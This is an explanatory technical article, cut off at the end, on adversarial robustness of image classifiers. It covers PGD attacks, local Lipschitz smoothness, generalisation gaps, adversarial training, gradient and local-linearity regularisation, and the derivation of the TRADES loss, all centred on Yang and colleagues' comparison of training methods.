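# Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training: local smoothness and generalisation gaps

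## What do robustness, local smoothness and generalisation gap mean?

Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training are three methods for training image classifiers to stay accurate when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. A network trained in the ordinary way may label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly, but it will often mislabel the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of this problem to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues studied it as a security problem in support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found it in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

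Robust networks tend to classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary networks do, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that it is avoidable. They found that in four standard image collections, pictures of different classes lie far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. They attributed the loss to the training methods, which either let the network's outputs change too sharply near the data or do not carry over well from training images to new ones. Their evidence is a comparison of six training methods by accuracy under attack, local smoothness and generalisation gap. These measures have exact definitions but are easy to misread.

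### Scores, attacks and accuracy

In an image classifier, a network takes the image as a list of numbers and computes a score for each class. The classifier then picks the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network turns 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into ten scores. As the image changes gradually, the scores also change gradually, but the chosen class stays the same until another class has a higher score, and then it changes abruptly. For this reason, as Brau and colleagues point out, people who call a classifier smooth always mean that its scores are smooth.

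An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. This way of measuring distance is called the ℓ∞ norm. The set of all images within ε of a given image is called a ball, although under this norm it is shaped like a cube. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, about 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale computers use to store colour values. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs from some of the ImageNet classes. These radii are small, but the attacker may change every pixel by the full amount at once.

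Finding a harmful change inside the ball is a search problem. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. The attacker has full access to the network and starts from its loss, a number that grows as the scores turn against the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then applies the same update again and again:

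x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π [ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ loss(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ) ]

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, y the correct label and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly α. The projection Π then clips any value more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range. A single step with α equal to ε is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method. PGD-10 takes ten steps. Yang and colleagues set α to ε/5, which is 0.0062 on CIFAR-10, so ten steps can move a pixel value by 2ε, just enough to cross from one edge of its range to the other.

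Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the correct answer at every point of the ball, and neither of the other two measures it exactly. True robust accuracy requires both correctness and stability. For example, no attack can change the output of a network that labels every image "frog", but that network is right about only one CIFAR-10 image in ten.

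Adversarial accuracy is always greater than or equal to true robust accuracy. A successful attack finds a point inside the ball that the classifier gets wrong, which proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the search missed it, and adversarial accuracy counts both cases as successes for the classifier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise treats any attack-based estimate as an upper bound, because someone may discover a more powerful attack.

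How much the bound overestimates the true value depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that PGD is a strong attack. For each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started the search from 100,000 random points in the ball and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. These findings may not hold for other networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, reported classifiers on which some attacks fail dramatically while at least one other works well. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two of the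 four are refinements of PGD, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack remains in common use; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, applies it to 1,024 validation images per model. Its result is still an upper bound, but usually a tighter one. Yang and colleagues used only PGD-10 for their main tables, so their adversarial accuracies are probably too high, although a second attack led them to similar conclusions.

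Checking the whole ball could in principle replace attacks, but Katz and colleagues proved, as Brau and colleagues recount, that complete checking is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Methods that need less computation prove robustness for some images and leave the rest undecided. A network's certified accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly and that such a method proves robust. Its true robust accuracy lies between this lower bound and the accuracy measured under attack.

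### Local smoothness and what it guarantees

Some proofs use the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on the change in a function's output divided by the change in its input. The local version applies this limit only near a given image. In the definition Yang and colleagues use, the scores are L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around an image if, for every other image within r, each score differs by at most L times the distance between the two images. Local smoothness means that this L is small.

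To link this to robustness, let m be the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, and suppose someone moves the image by a distance d of at most r.

1. The score of the correct class falls by at most L·d.
2. The score of any other class rises by at most L·d.
3. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2L·d, and it stays positive as long as d is smaller than m/(2L).

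For example, an image with a margin of 3 and a local constant of 20 has a safe distance of 3/40, or 0.075, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031. No attack within 0.075, known or unknown, can change the answer, provided the constant holds that far out. If it holds only within 0.031, the guarantee stops there too, which is still enough against an attacker who must stay inside that radius.

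If the constant is 60 instead, the safe distance drops to 0.025, and changes between 0.025 and 0.031 fall outside the guarantee. An adversarial example may or may not exist in that range. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) notes in its review of earlier work that small Lipschitz bounds guarantee robustness, but large ones do not prove weakness. L also means little without the margin m, since doubling every score doubles both and leaves the safe distance unchanged.

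Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave a lower limit for each input on how much an attacker must change it. They describe their guarantees as the first formal ones of this kind. Their analysis covered differentiable functions, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended it to ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly. The factor of 2 in the bound applies to the ℓ∞ norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive the general form, in which the divisor for the ℓₚ norm is 2^(1−1/p) times L. For ordinary straight-line distance (p = 2), the factor is √2.

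Without further information about the network, m/(2L) is the largest safe distance that can be guaranteed. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows this with a function for which a change of exactly that size lowers the correct score by m/2 and raises a rival score by m/2, so that the two tie. In a real network, the true safe distance is larger than m/(2L) if no change of that size moves both scores in opposite directions at the maximum rate, L.

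### How Yang and colleagues measured smoothness

The hard part is finding L. Anyone can compute a valid upper limit for a standard feed-forward network by multiplying together the constants of its layers, but Brau and colleagues call the usual result overly pessimistic, and a very large L makes the safe distance uselessly small. Exact local constants are available only for small networks, according to Luo and colleagues. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated smoothness by search. Their empirical Lipschitz constant is

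(1/n) · Σᵢ max { ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖∞ : x′ᵢ within ε of xᵢ }

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- f(xᵢ) is the list of scores for the i-th image, and f(x′ᵢ) the list for an altered version of it.
- The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the scores, ten of them on CIFAR-10.
- The denominator is the largest change to any pixel value.
- The maximum picks out the altered version, among all those within ε, for which this ratio is highest.
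- The sum and the factor 1/n average these maxima over the n images.

The search for each maximum was much like PGD, with ten steps of size ε/5, but each step moved in the direction that increases the ratio instead of the loss. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the result on test images is 26.23.

This number is a different thing from the L of the three-line argument. L limits the change in any single score, whereas the numerator here adds up the changes in all of them. With ten classes the sum is at least as large as the biggest single change and at most ten times as large. Even if every search had found the true maximum, a value of 26.23 would fit average per-score constants anywhere from about 2.6 to 26.2. (The sum brings a small convenience: it already contains both the fall of the correct score and the rise of the rival, so a true limit K on the summed ratio would give a safe distance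 of m/K, with no factor of 2.)

The averaging matters more. Suppose that 99 images have a constant of 10 and one has a constant of 1,000. The average is 19.9, which is not close to any of them and is far too low for the one image that an attacker would choose. *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, the researchers' informal account of their work on the UCSD ML blog, defends averaging on the grounds that they wanted networks that are smooth on average and accepted that some outliers might remain. That aim is sensible for comparing training methods, but smoothness on average does not protect any particular image.

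Every altered image the search tries gives a ratio no higher than the true maximum, so if ten steps miss the steepest place in the ball, the estimate is too low and the network looks smoother than it is. A certificate needs an upper bound on L for the image in question, but the empirical constant is an average of lower bounds, so it certifies nothing. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction about CLEVER, Weng and colleagues' method for estimating local constants from sampled gradients, which gives a tighter estimate but no formal certificate. The smoothness search and PGD-10 also both follow gradients for ten steps, so a network whose gradients point the wrong way could look both smooth and robust when it is neither.

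The word "smooth" has a second meaning in optimisation theory, where a smooth function is one whose gradient changes slowly. A function can have one kind of smoothness without the other. The function 100x has a constant gradient, so it is perfectly smooth in the optimisation sense, yet its Lipschitz constant is 100. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces joined at such kinks, so they can be very smooth in the Lipschitz sense without being smooth in the optimisation sense. When Yang and colleagues call a network smooth, they mean that its scores change little within the perturbation radius, even if its gradient changes abruptly there.

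### The two generalisation gaps

A network can nearly memorise its training images and still do poorly on new ones. The clean generalisation gap measures this as clean accuracy on the training set minus clean accuracy on the test set, in percentage points. The adversarial generalisation gap is the same subtraction using adversarial accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly after an attack.

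Yang and colleagues' results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 illustrate both gaps. The network labels 99.84% of the unaltered training images and 83.51% of the unaltered test images correctly, a clean gap of 16.33 points. Under the PGD-10 attack, its test accuracy is 43.51% and the adversarial gap is 49.94 points. Adding these two figures gives its accuracy on attacked training images, 93.45%. Much of the network's robustness on its training images therefore does not carry over to new images.

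The adversarial gap, the difference between training and test accuracy under attack, depends on the attack used, so it should be reported with the attack's name. Both accuracies are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, but their difference is not a bound on the true gap. A stronger attack can shrink or widen the measured gap, depending on whether it lowers training or test accuracy more.

A small gap can also come from a network that has learned little. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network in the same comparison has an adversarial gap of 0.00 points. Its adversarial accuracy on the test images is 0.00%, so it must be 0.00% on the training images as well. Gradient regularisation, which adds to ordinary training a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, is a less extreme case. Its adversarial accuracy is about 25% on the training images and 21% on the test images,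 a gap of 3.94 points. The adversarially trained network has a gap of 49.94 points, but it withstands PGD-10 on about twice as many test images as the gradient-regularised network.

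## What does adversarial training minimise, and why should it smooth a network?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss on the training images small. The usual loss is cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can produce:

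min over θ of E [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to the image and E for the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. If the expression is close to zero, the network classifies almost every image correctly throughout the ball around it. In practice, training minimises the highest loss that PGD finds, which may be lower than the true maximum.

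### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255 each. One weight update then goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images and add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Run the seven PGD steps from that starting point, with the weights held fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels. The clean images play no part in this loss.
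4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, treating the altered images as fixed inputs, and update the weights.

The last step needs justification because the worst change to an image depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the exact maximum, the gradient at that maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, since ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. The case for this step is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily during training. They also saw no benefit from using several random starts per image, since each image gets a new start whenever training returns to it.

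Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as a whole update in ordinary training. Seven inner steps and one weight update therefore take eight pairs of passes instead of one. The measured increase in training time is somewhat smaller, probably because the inner passes do not need gradients for the weights. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, reported that seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 12.10 hours, about six times the 2.06 hours for ordinary training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used 30 inner steps on the much larger ImageNet dataset, and training took 36 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores.

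With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. The success of adversarial training also depended heavily on network size. Some small networks that could learn to classify clean images accurately learned nothing useful when trained against PGD and gave every image the same label.

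### The first-order argument for smoothing

Nothing in the min-max loss mentions smoothness. The connection appears when one replaces the loss near an image with a straight-line approximation. Each pixel value then contributes its own slope times its own change, and the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The contributions add up to

max over δ of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε · Σⱼ |∂loss/∂xⱼ|

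where the sum runs over all pixel values. To first order, then, the worst loss is the clean loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient.

Many small slopes can make this sum large. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a slope of only 0.01. With ε at 0.031, the worst change raises the loss by 0.031 × 30.72, or about 0.95. If the clean loss was 0.05, the probability of the correct class falls from 95% to about 37%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the loss by about 0.017. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) call this accumulation the mark of adversarial noise. They also proved that training on a loss that is half clean and half adversarial equals, to first order, ordinary training plus a gradient penalty of weight ε/2.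 By the same argument, the weight is ε if the loss uses only attacked images.

A network trained this way should therefore have small input gradients, so its loss should change little near each input. Local smoothness, however, concerns the scores rather than the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the scores, where each weight is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct value (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). When the network is confidently right, all these weights are close to zero, so the loss can be almost flat even where the scores are steep.

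A related problem is that the loss compares the perturbed output only with the label, not with the clean output. Suppose two networks for a two-class problem both give the correct class a probability of 0.90 under the worst change within 0.031. Both have an adversarial loss of 0.105, so adversarial training does not favour either, even if the first gave the correct class 0.95 on the clean image and the second gave it 0.9999. The margin between the two class scores would then have fallen from 2.9 to 2.2 in the first network and from 9.2 to 2.2 in the second, a change about nine times as large over the same distance.

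The adversarial loss can even favour the less smooth network. If the attack fails on an image, doubling all the scores makes the network more confident everywhere in the ball, which lowers the loss but also doubles the local Lipschitz constant. On such images, the loss favours a slope that is small relative to the margin. On images where the attack still succeeds, larger scores raise the loss, so it favours the smoother network.

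*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that one type of adversarial training is exactly equivalent to penalising an operator norm, which is the largest factor by which the network, linearised at an image, can stretch a small change. The loss in this theorem measures the distance between the scores for the clean image and those for the perturbed one. The theorem does not cover Mądry and colleagues' loss, which uses labels. For that loss, the first-order argument gives a reason to expect smoother networks but no guarantee.

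### Where the approximation fails

The straight-line approximation is exact only in the limit as the perturbation shrinks to zero. Over a real perturbation radius, the loss may bend upwards. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) analysed this with a quadratic approximation, which adds a curvature term to the slope. In one dimension, suppose that the slope at the image is 1 and that the classifier errs once the loss has risen by 1. For the same loss and gradient at the image, the attacker must move a distance of 1 with no curvature, 0.5 with a curvature of 4, and 0.25 with a curvature of 24.

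The fast gradient sign method takes the step that would increase the loss most if the loss were linear, so comparing it with PGD gives a rough test of the linear approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 4/255. An ordinarily trained network kept 38.0% accuracy under the single-step attack but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After some extra training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The linear approximation is therefore poor for ordinary networks and fairly good for adversarially trained ones.

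Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their own experiments that the first-order term dominates in practice. The results conflict less than they appear to. An ordinary network of this kind classifies about 95% of clean images correctly, so the single linear step causes more than half of the accuracy loss that PGD does. But the step fails to change the network's answer on over a third of the images misclassified under PGD, which is too many to ignore in training.

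To test whether lower curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. A ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, trained this way reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and 0.0% after ordinary training. Flattening the loss can apparently provide most of the benefit, though some of it seems to require adversarial examples.

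Vision scientists now also study adversarially trained networks. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) compares them with standard networks and with networks built to tolerate small shifts of the image. Adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the networks' internal representations, to below that of the input, while building in tolerance to shifts reduced it only slightly. The result does not bear directly on the curvature of the loss, which is a different quantity. Adversarial training also often lowered accuracy on ordinary test images in these experiments.

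### Gradient regularisation

If adversarial training works partly by shrinking the input gradient, one could penalise the gradient directly and skip the attack. This is gradient regularisation. Finlay and Oberman minimise

loss(x) + (λ/2) · ‖∇loss(x)‖²

with the norm chosen to suit the attack. Against changes limited per pixel, it is the sum of absolute values from the first-order argument; against changes limited in straight-line distance, it is the ordinary length of the gradient. The square comes from a softer model of the attacker, who may move any distance but pays a cost that grows with the distance squared.

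Training on this penalty exactly means differentiating a gradient, which is slow for large networks. Finlay and Oberman therefore estimate it from two values of the loss. For the ordinary length, the estimate is

‖∇loss(x)‖₂² ≈ [ (loss(x + h·d) − loss(x)) / h ]²

where d is the gradient scaled to length 1 and h is a small step, 0.01 in their experiments. Moving a distance h along d raises the loss by about h times the length of the gradient, so dividing by h recovers the length and squaring gives the penalty. The weight update treats d as a constant. For attacks limited per pixel, d is instead the sign of each gradient entry divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values, which gives the squared sum of absolute values up to a constant factor.

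The appendix of Yang and colleagues omits the outer square from this estimate, so the printed formula would approximate the length of the gradient, not the squared length. They used Finlay and Oberman's public code, so the mistake is probably only in the text. Their choice of norm may matter more. The appendix gives the penalty with the ordinary length, although every attack in the comparison limits the change per pixel. The clean accuracies suggest they did run this version. Their gradient-regularised CIFAR-10 network has a clean error of 19.26%, close to the 20.31% Finlay and Oberman report for the ordinary length at λ = 1 and far from their 9.02% for the sum of absolute values at the same λ.

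Finlay and Oberman's per-pixel version had considerably higher accuracy under attack than the 21% that Yang and colleagues measured. At 8/255, it classified 41.3% of 1,000 test images correctly under the most damaging of four kinds of attack on each image. Training took 5.15 hours, less than half the time of adversarial training. The network trained adversarially at a radius of 8/255 reached 54.0%, almost 13 points more than gradient regularisation, though its clean error was higher (16.33%). Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as only about 5 points more robust, which fits the network they trained at 2/255.

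The method's weakness is that it measures the slope at the data point. If the loss is flat at an image but rises steeply a short distance away, the penalty is still close to zero. The finite-difference step extends only slightly beyond the point. In the per-pixel version, a step of 0.01 spread over 3,072 values changes each by about 0.00018, less than 1/170 of the attacker's 0.031.

Finlay and Oberman's robustness bound accounts for this with a separate term, ω(ε), which is the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds the linear prediction within a distance ε. A small gradient protects an image only if ω is small too. They estimated ω by sampling. At a straight-line distance of 1, it was 3.13 for the ordinary network, 0.06 after adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.05 with the strong gradient penalty, so penalising the slope at the image did seem to flatten the loss around it. However,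 sampling can underestimate ω. For the per-pixel network with λ = 1, the bound implied an error of at most 55.30% at 8/255, but the attacks produced 58.69%.

### What the inner steps add

A multi-step attack such as PGD can find steep rises in the loss away from the image because it recomputes the gradient at each step. PGD starts from a random point in the ball, where the slope may be quite different from the slope at the image, and follows the loss uphill. If it finds a steep rise, the next weight update lowers the loss at the top of that rise. Over many passes through the data, training lowers high losses at many places in each ball, but only at those the attack reaches.

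With too few steps this breaks down. Qin and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network with different numbers of inner steps, at a radius of 8/255, and tested it with a strong attack that aims at each wrong class in turn:

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 84.4 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

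In networks trained with one or two steps, the loss was jagged around each image, so the short attack failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. Using more than four steps made almost no difference.

The failure can happen suddenly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a measure of how closely input gradients at nearby points align fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch (one pass through the training data) of single-step training. Researchers call the accompanying loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, which also affects multi-step training. Keeping the loss nearly linear around each input may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but Sivashankar found that it isn't necessary in experiments on a simple network (*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic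 Overfitting*, 2021).

### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues turned this observation into a training method. Their local linearity measure is the largest departure of the loss from its straight-line approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x) |

Unlike the gradient at the image, γ is large when a level stretch ends in a steep rise inside the ball. It also gives a simple bound. For every allowed change δ,

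| loss(x + δ) − loss(x) | ≤ | δ·∇loss(x) | + γ(ε, x)

so the loss can change only by as much as the slope predicts plus the departure from the straight line. Local linearity regularisation penalises both parts:

loss(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·| δ*·∇loss(x) |

Here δ* is the change at which the straight-line approximation fails most. Each update searches for δ* with a few gradient steps, much as adversarial training searches for the change that gives the highest loss. It then adds the two penalties to the clean loss.

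The second penalty limits the slope of the loss, because a loss can be linear and still steep. A loss that rises at a constant rate of 100 has a γ of zero but is easy to attack. This is less of a danger with cross-entropy. Qin and colleagues showed that, under a local quadratic approximation, a small γ also limits the slope on images that the network classifies with reasonable confidence. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with the γ penalty alone and two inner steps gave 44.50% adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0%. The slope penalty still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

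Local linearity regularisation needs fewer inner steps because a straighter loss is easier to search. On ImageNet at 4/255, a network trained this way with two steps reached 47.0% adversarial accuracy after 7 hours, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 steps. Qin and colleagues tested both on only 1,000 images. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both methods had close to 6% adversarial accuracy and local linearity regularisation had lower clean accuracy, 51.2% compared with 64.1%.

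On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues' method reached 52.81% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training with the same architecture. Between a weaker attack and this one, accuracy dropped by 5.5 points for the adversarially trained network and 2.1 points for theirs. They suggest that some gradient obfuscation may remain even with full adversarial training.

Yang and colleagues obtained a very different result with their own implementation of local linearity regularisation. At nearly the same radius, its accuracy under PGD-10 was 22.05%, about half that of adversarial training in their comparison. Its clean accuracy was higher than that of Qin and colleagues' network (91.44% against 86.28%), which would be consistent with a much lighter penalty. Yang and colleagues say they did not tune any method for its best performance, so the low score may reflect their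 settings more than the method.

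## What does TRADES minimise, and what does its weight control?

TRADES compares the network's output on a perturbed image with its output on the clean image, whereas adversarial training compares it only with the label. A separate term in the TRADES loss trains the network to label clean images correctly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) derived this loss in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by dividing a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds.

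### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives a wrong answer somewhere within ε, so it equals 100% minus true robust accuracy. It is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when they are unaltered. Boundary error is the share that it gets right when unaltered but wrong somewhere else within ε, which means the decision boundary, where the answer changes, passes within ε of them.

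Zhang and colleagues work with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of a single score f(x) is the prediction, so f(x)·y is positive when the prediction is right:

R_nat = Pr[ f(X)·Y ≤ 0 ]

R_bdy = Pr[ f(X)·Y > 0 and X lies within ε of the decision boundary ]

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

No input counts towards both natural error and boundary error, so the two add up exactly to the robust error. For example, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 83.51% clean accuracy and 43.51% accuracy under PGD-10, so its natural error is 16.49% and its boundary error is at least 40.00%.

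Reducing natural error can increase boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a line from 0 to 1, cut into intervals of length ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. This trade-off arises because the two classes touch. If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, as Yang and colleagues found in standard image datasets, some classifier has neither kind of error.

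### How a surrogate loss bounds both errors

Gradient-based training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training usually minimises a surrogate loss φ(f(x)·y) instead, which falls gradually as the score moves towards the correct side.

Zhang and colleagues require φ to be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it leads to the right class. Suppose that, for some input, the positive class has probability η. A score α then has an expected loss of

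η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α)

The loss is calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the lowest expected loss reachable with a score of the wrong sign (or zero) is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss overall. For the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), with η = 0.8, the best score is 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.4. The best score that is not positive is 0, which gives an expected loss of 1.0. Choosing the wrong class therefore raises the expected surrogate loss by at least 0.6. It also raises the probability of a mistake by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

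For other losses the two quantities differ, and a function ψ converts between them. The bound follows in four steps, where R* is the lowest value any classifier could reach.

1. By the decomposition, R_rob − R*_nat = (R_nat − R*_nat) + R_bdy.
2. By calibration, R_nat − R*_nat is at most ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ), where R_φ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs.
3. R_bdy is at most the share of all inputs, correctly classified or not, that have a point x′ within ε where the score has the opposite sign.
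4. At such a point f(x)·f(x′) is negative. If φ is at least 1 for negative values and never below 0, then φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 there, for any positive λ. Its average is therefore at least as large as the share in step 3.

Together these give

R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(X)·f(x′)/λ) ]

Zhang and colleagues call this the tightest possible bound that holds for all classifiers and all data distributions. They prove that, for any value of the left-hand side between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the bound is almost exact. The classifier in the proof gives every input the same label, so it has no decision boundary and its boundary error is zero. A small λ makes the last term of the bound close to zero. The proof therefore gives little indication of how tight the bound is for a classifier with a substantial boundary error.

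They also measured the gap between the two sides of the bound on a network that separates the handwritten digits 1 and 3. For four values of λ, the gap was between 0.0059 and 0.0068, which they describe as very small. But the robust error itself was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice as large as the error.

### The loss in practice

For a network with many classes, let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network computes from its scores. The loss for one image is

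cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where x′ ranges over the ball around x, and β stands for 1/λ. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

Two networks with the same adversarial loss can have very different divergences. In the earlier two-class example, both networks give the correct class a probability of 0.90 under the worst change. The divergence is 0.017 for the network that gave that class 0.95 on the clean image and 0.105 for the one that gave it 0.9999. With β at 6, their total losses are 0.15 and 0.63, so TRADES strongly favours the network whose output changed less.

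The divergence term does not use labels, so a network can make it small by giving the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Only the cross-entropy term pushes that answer towards the correct one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore describes the aim of TRADES as an invariant classifier, not one with a small adversarial loss. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that one can also compute the divergence term on unlabelled images.

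TRADES thus penalises local change directly, but it does so in the probabilities, while the empirical Lipschitz constant measures change in the scores. For two classes and small changes,

KL ≈ ½ · p·(1 − p) · (change in margin)²

where p is the clean probability of one class. The factor p·(1 − p) is 0.0475 at a probability of 0.95 but only 0.0001 at 0.9999. A fall in the correct class's probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the margin by 2.3, three times as much as a fall from 0.95 to 0.90, yet its divergence is about 25 times smaller. The scores of a very confident network can therefore be steep at little cost.

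The theorem motivates the practical loss but does not cover it, and the evidence that the loss works comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues omit ψ⁻¹, describe the extension to many classes as a heuristic, and move λ from inside the surrogate to a weight in front of it. The divergence is also not an upper bound on the boundary error. If a perturbation changes the two class probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class changes but the divergence is only 0.0008, while the argument for the bound requires at least 1.

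On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.031, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 128 images and compute the network's outputs on them.
2. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, to each image. At the clean image the divergence is zero and so is its gradient, so a search that started there would never move.
3. Take ten PGD steps of 0.007 each in the direction that raises the divergence from the clean output, and clip the result to the ball after every step.
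4. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean images and add β times the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs.
5. Update the weights using the gradient of this sum, which passes through both outputs.

Zhang and colleagues contrast TRADES with adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that also penalises the difference between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. Logit pairing measures this difference as a straight-line distance, which they say has no guarantee, and its attack chooses perturbations that raise the loss against the label.

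### What β controls

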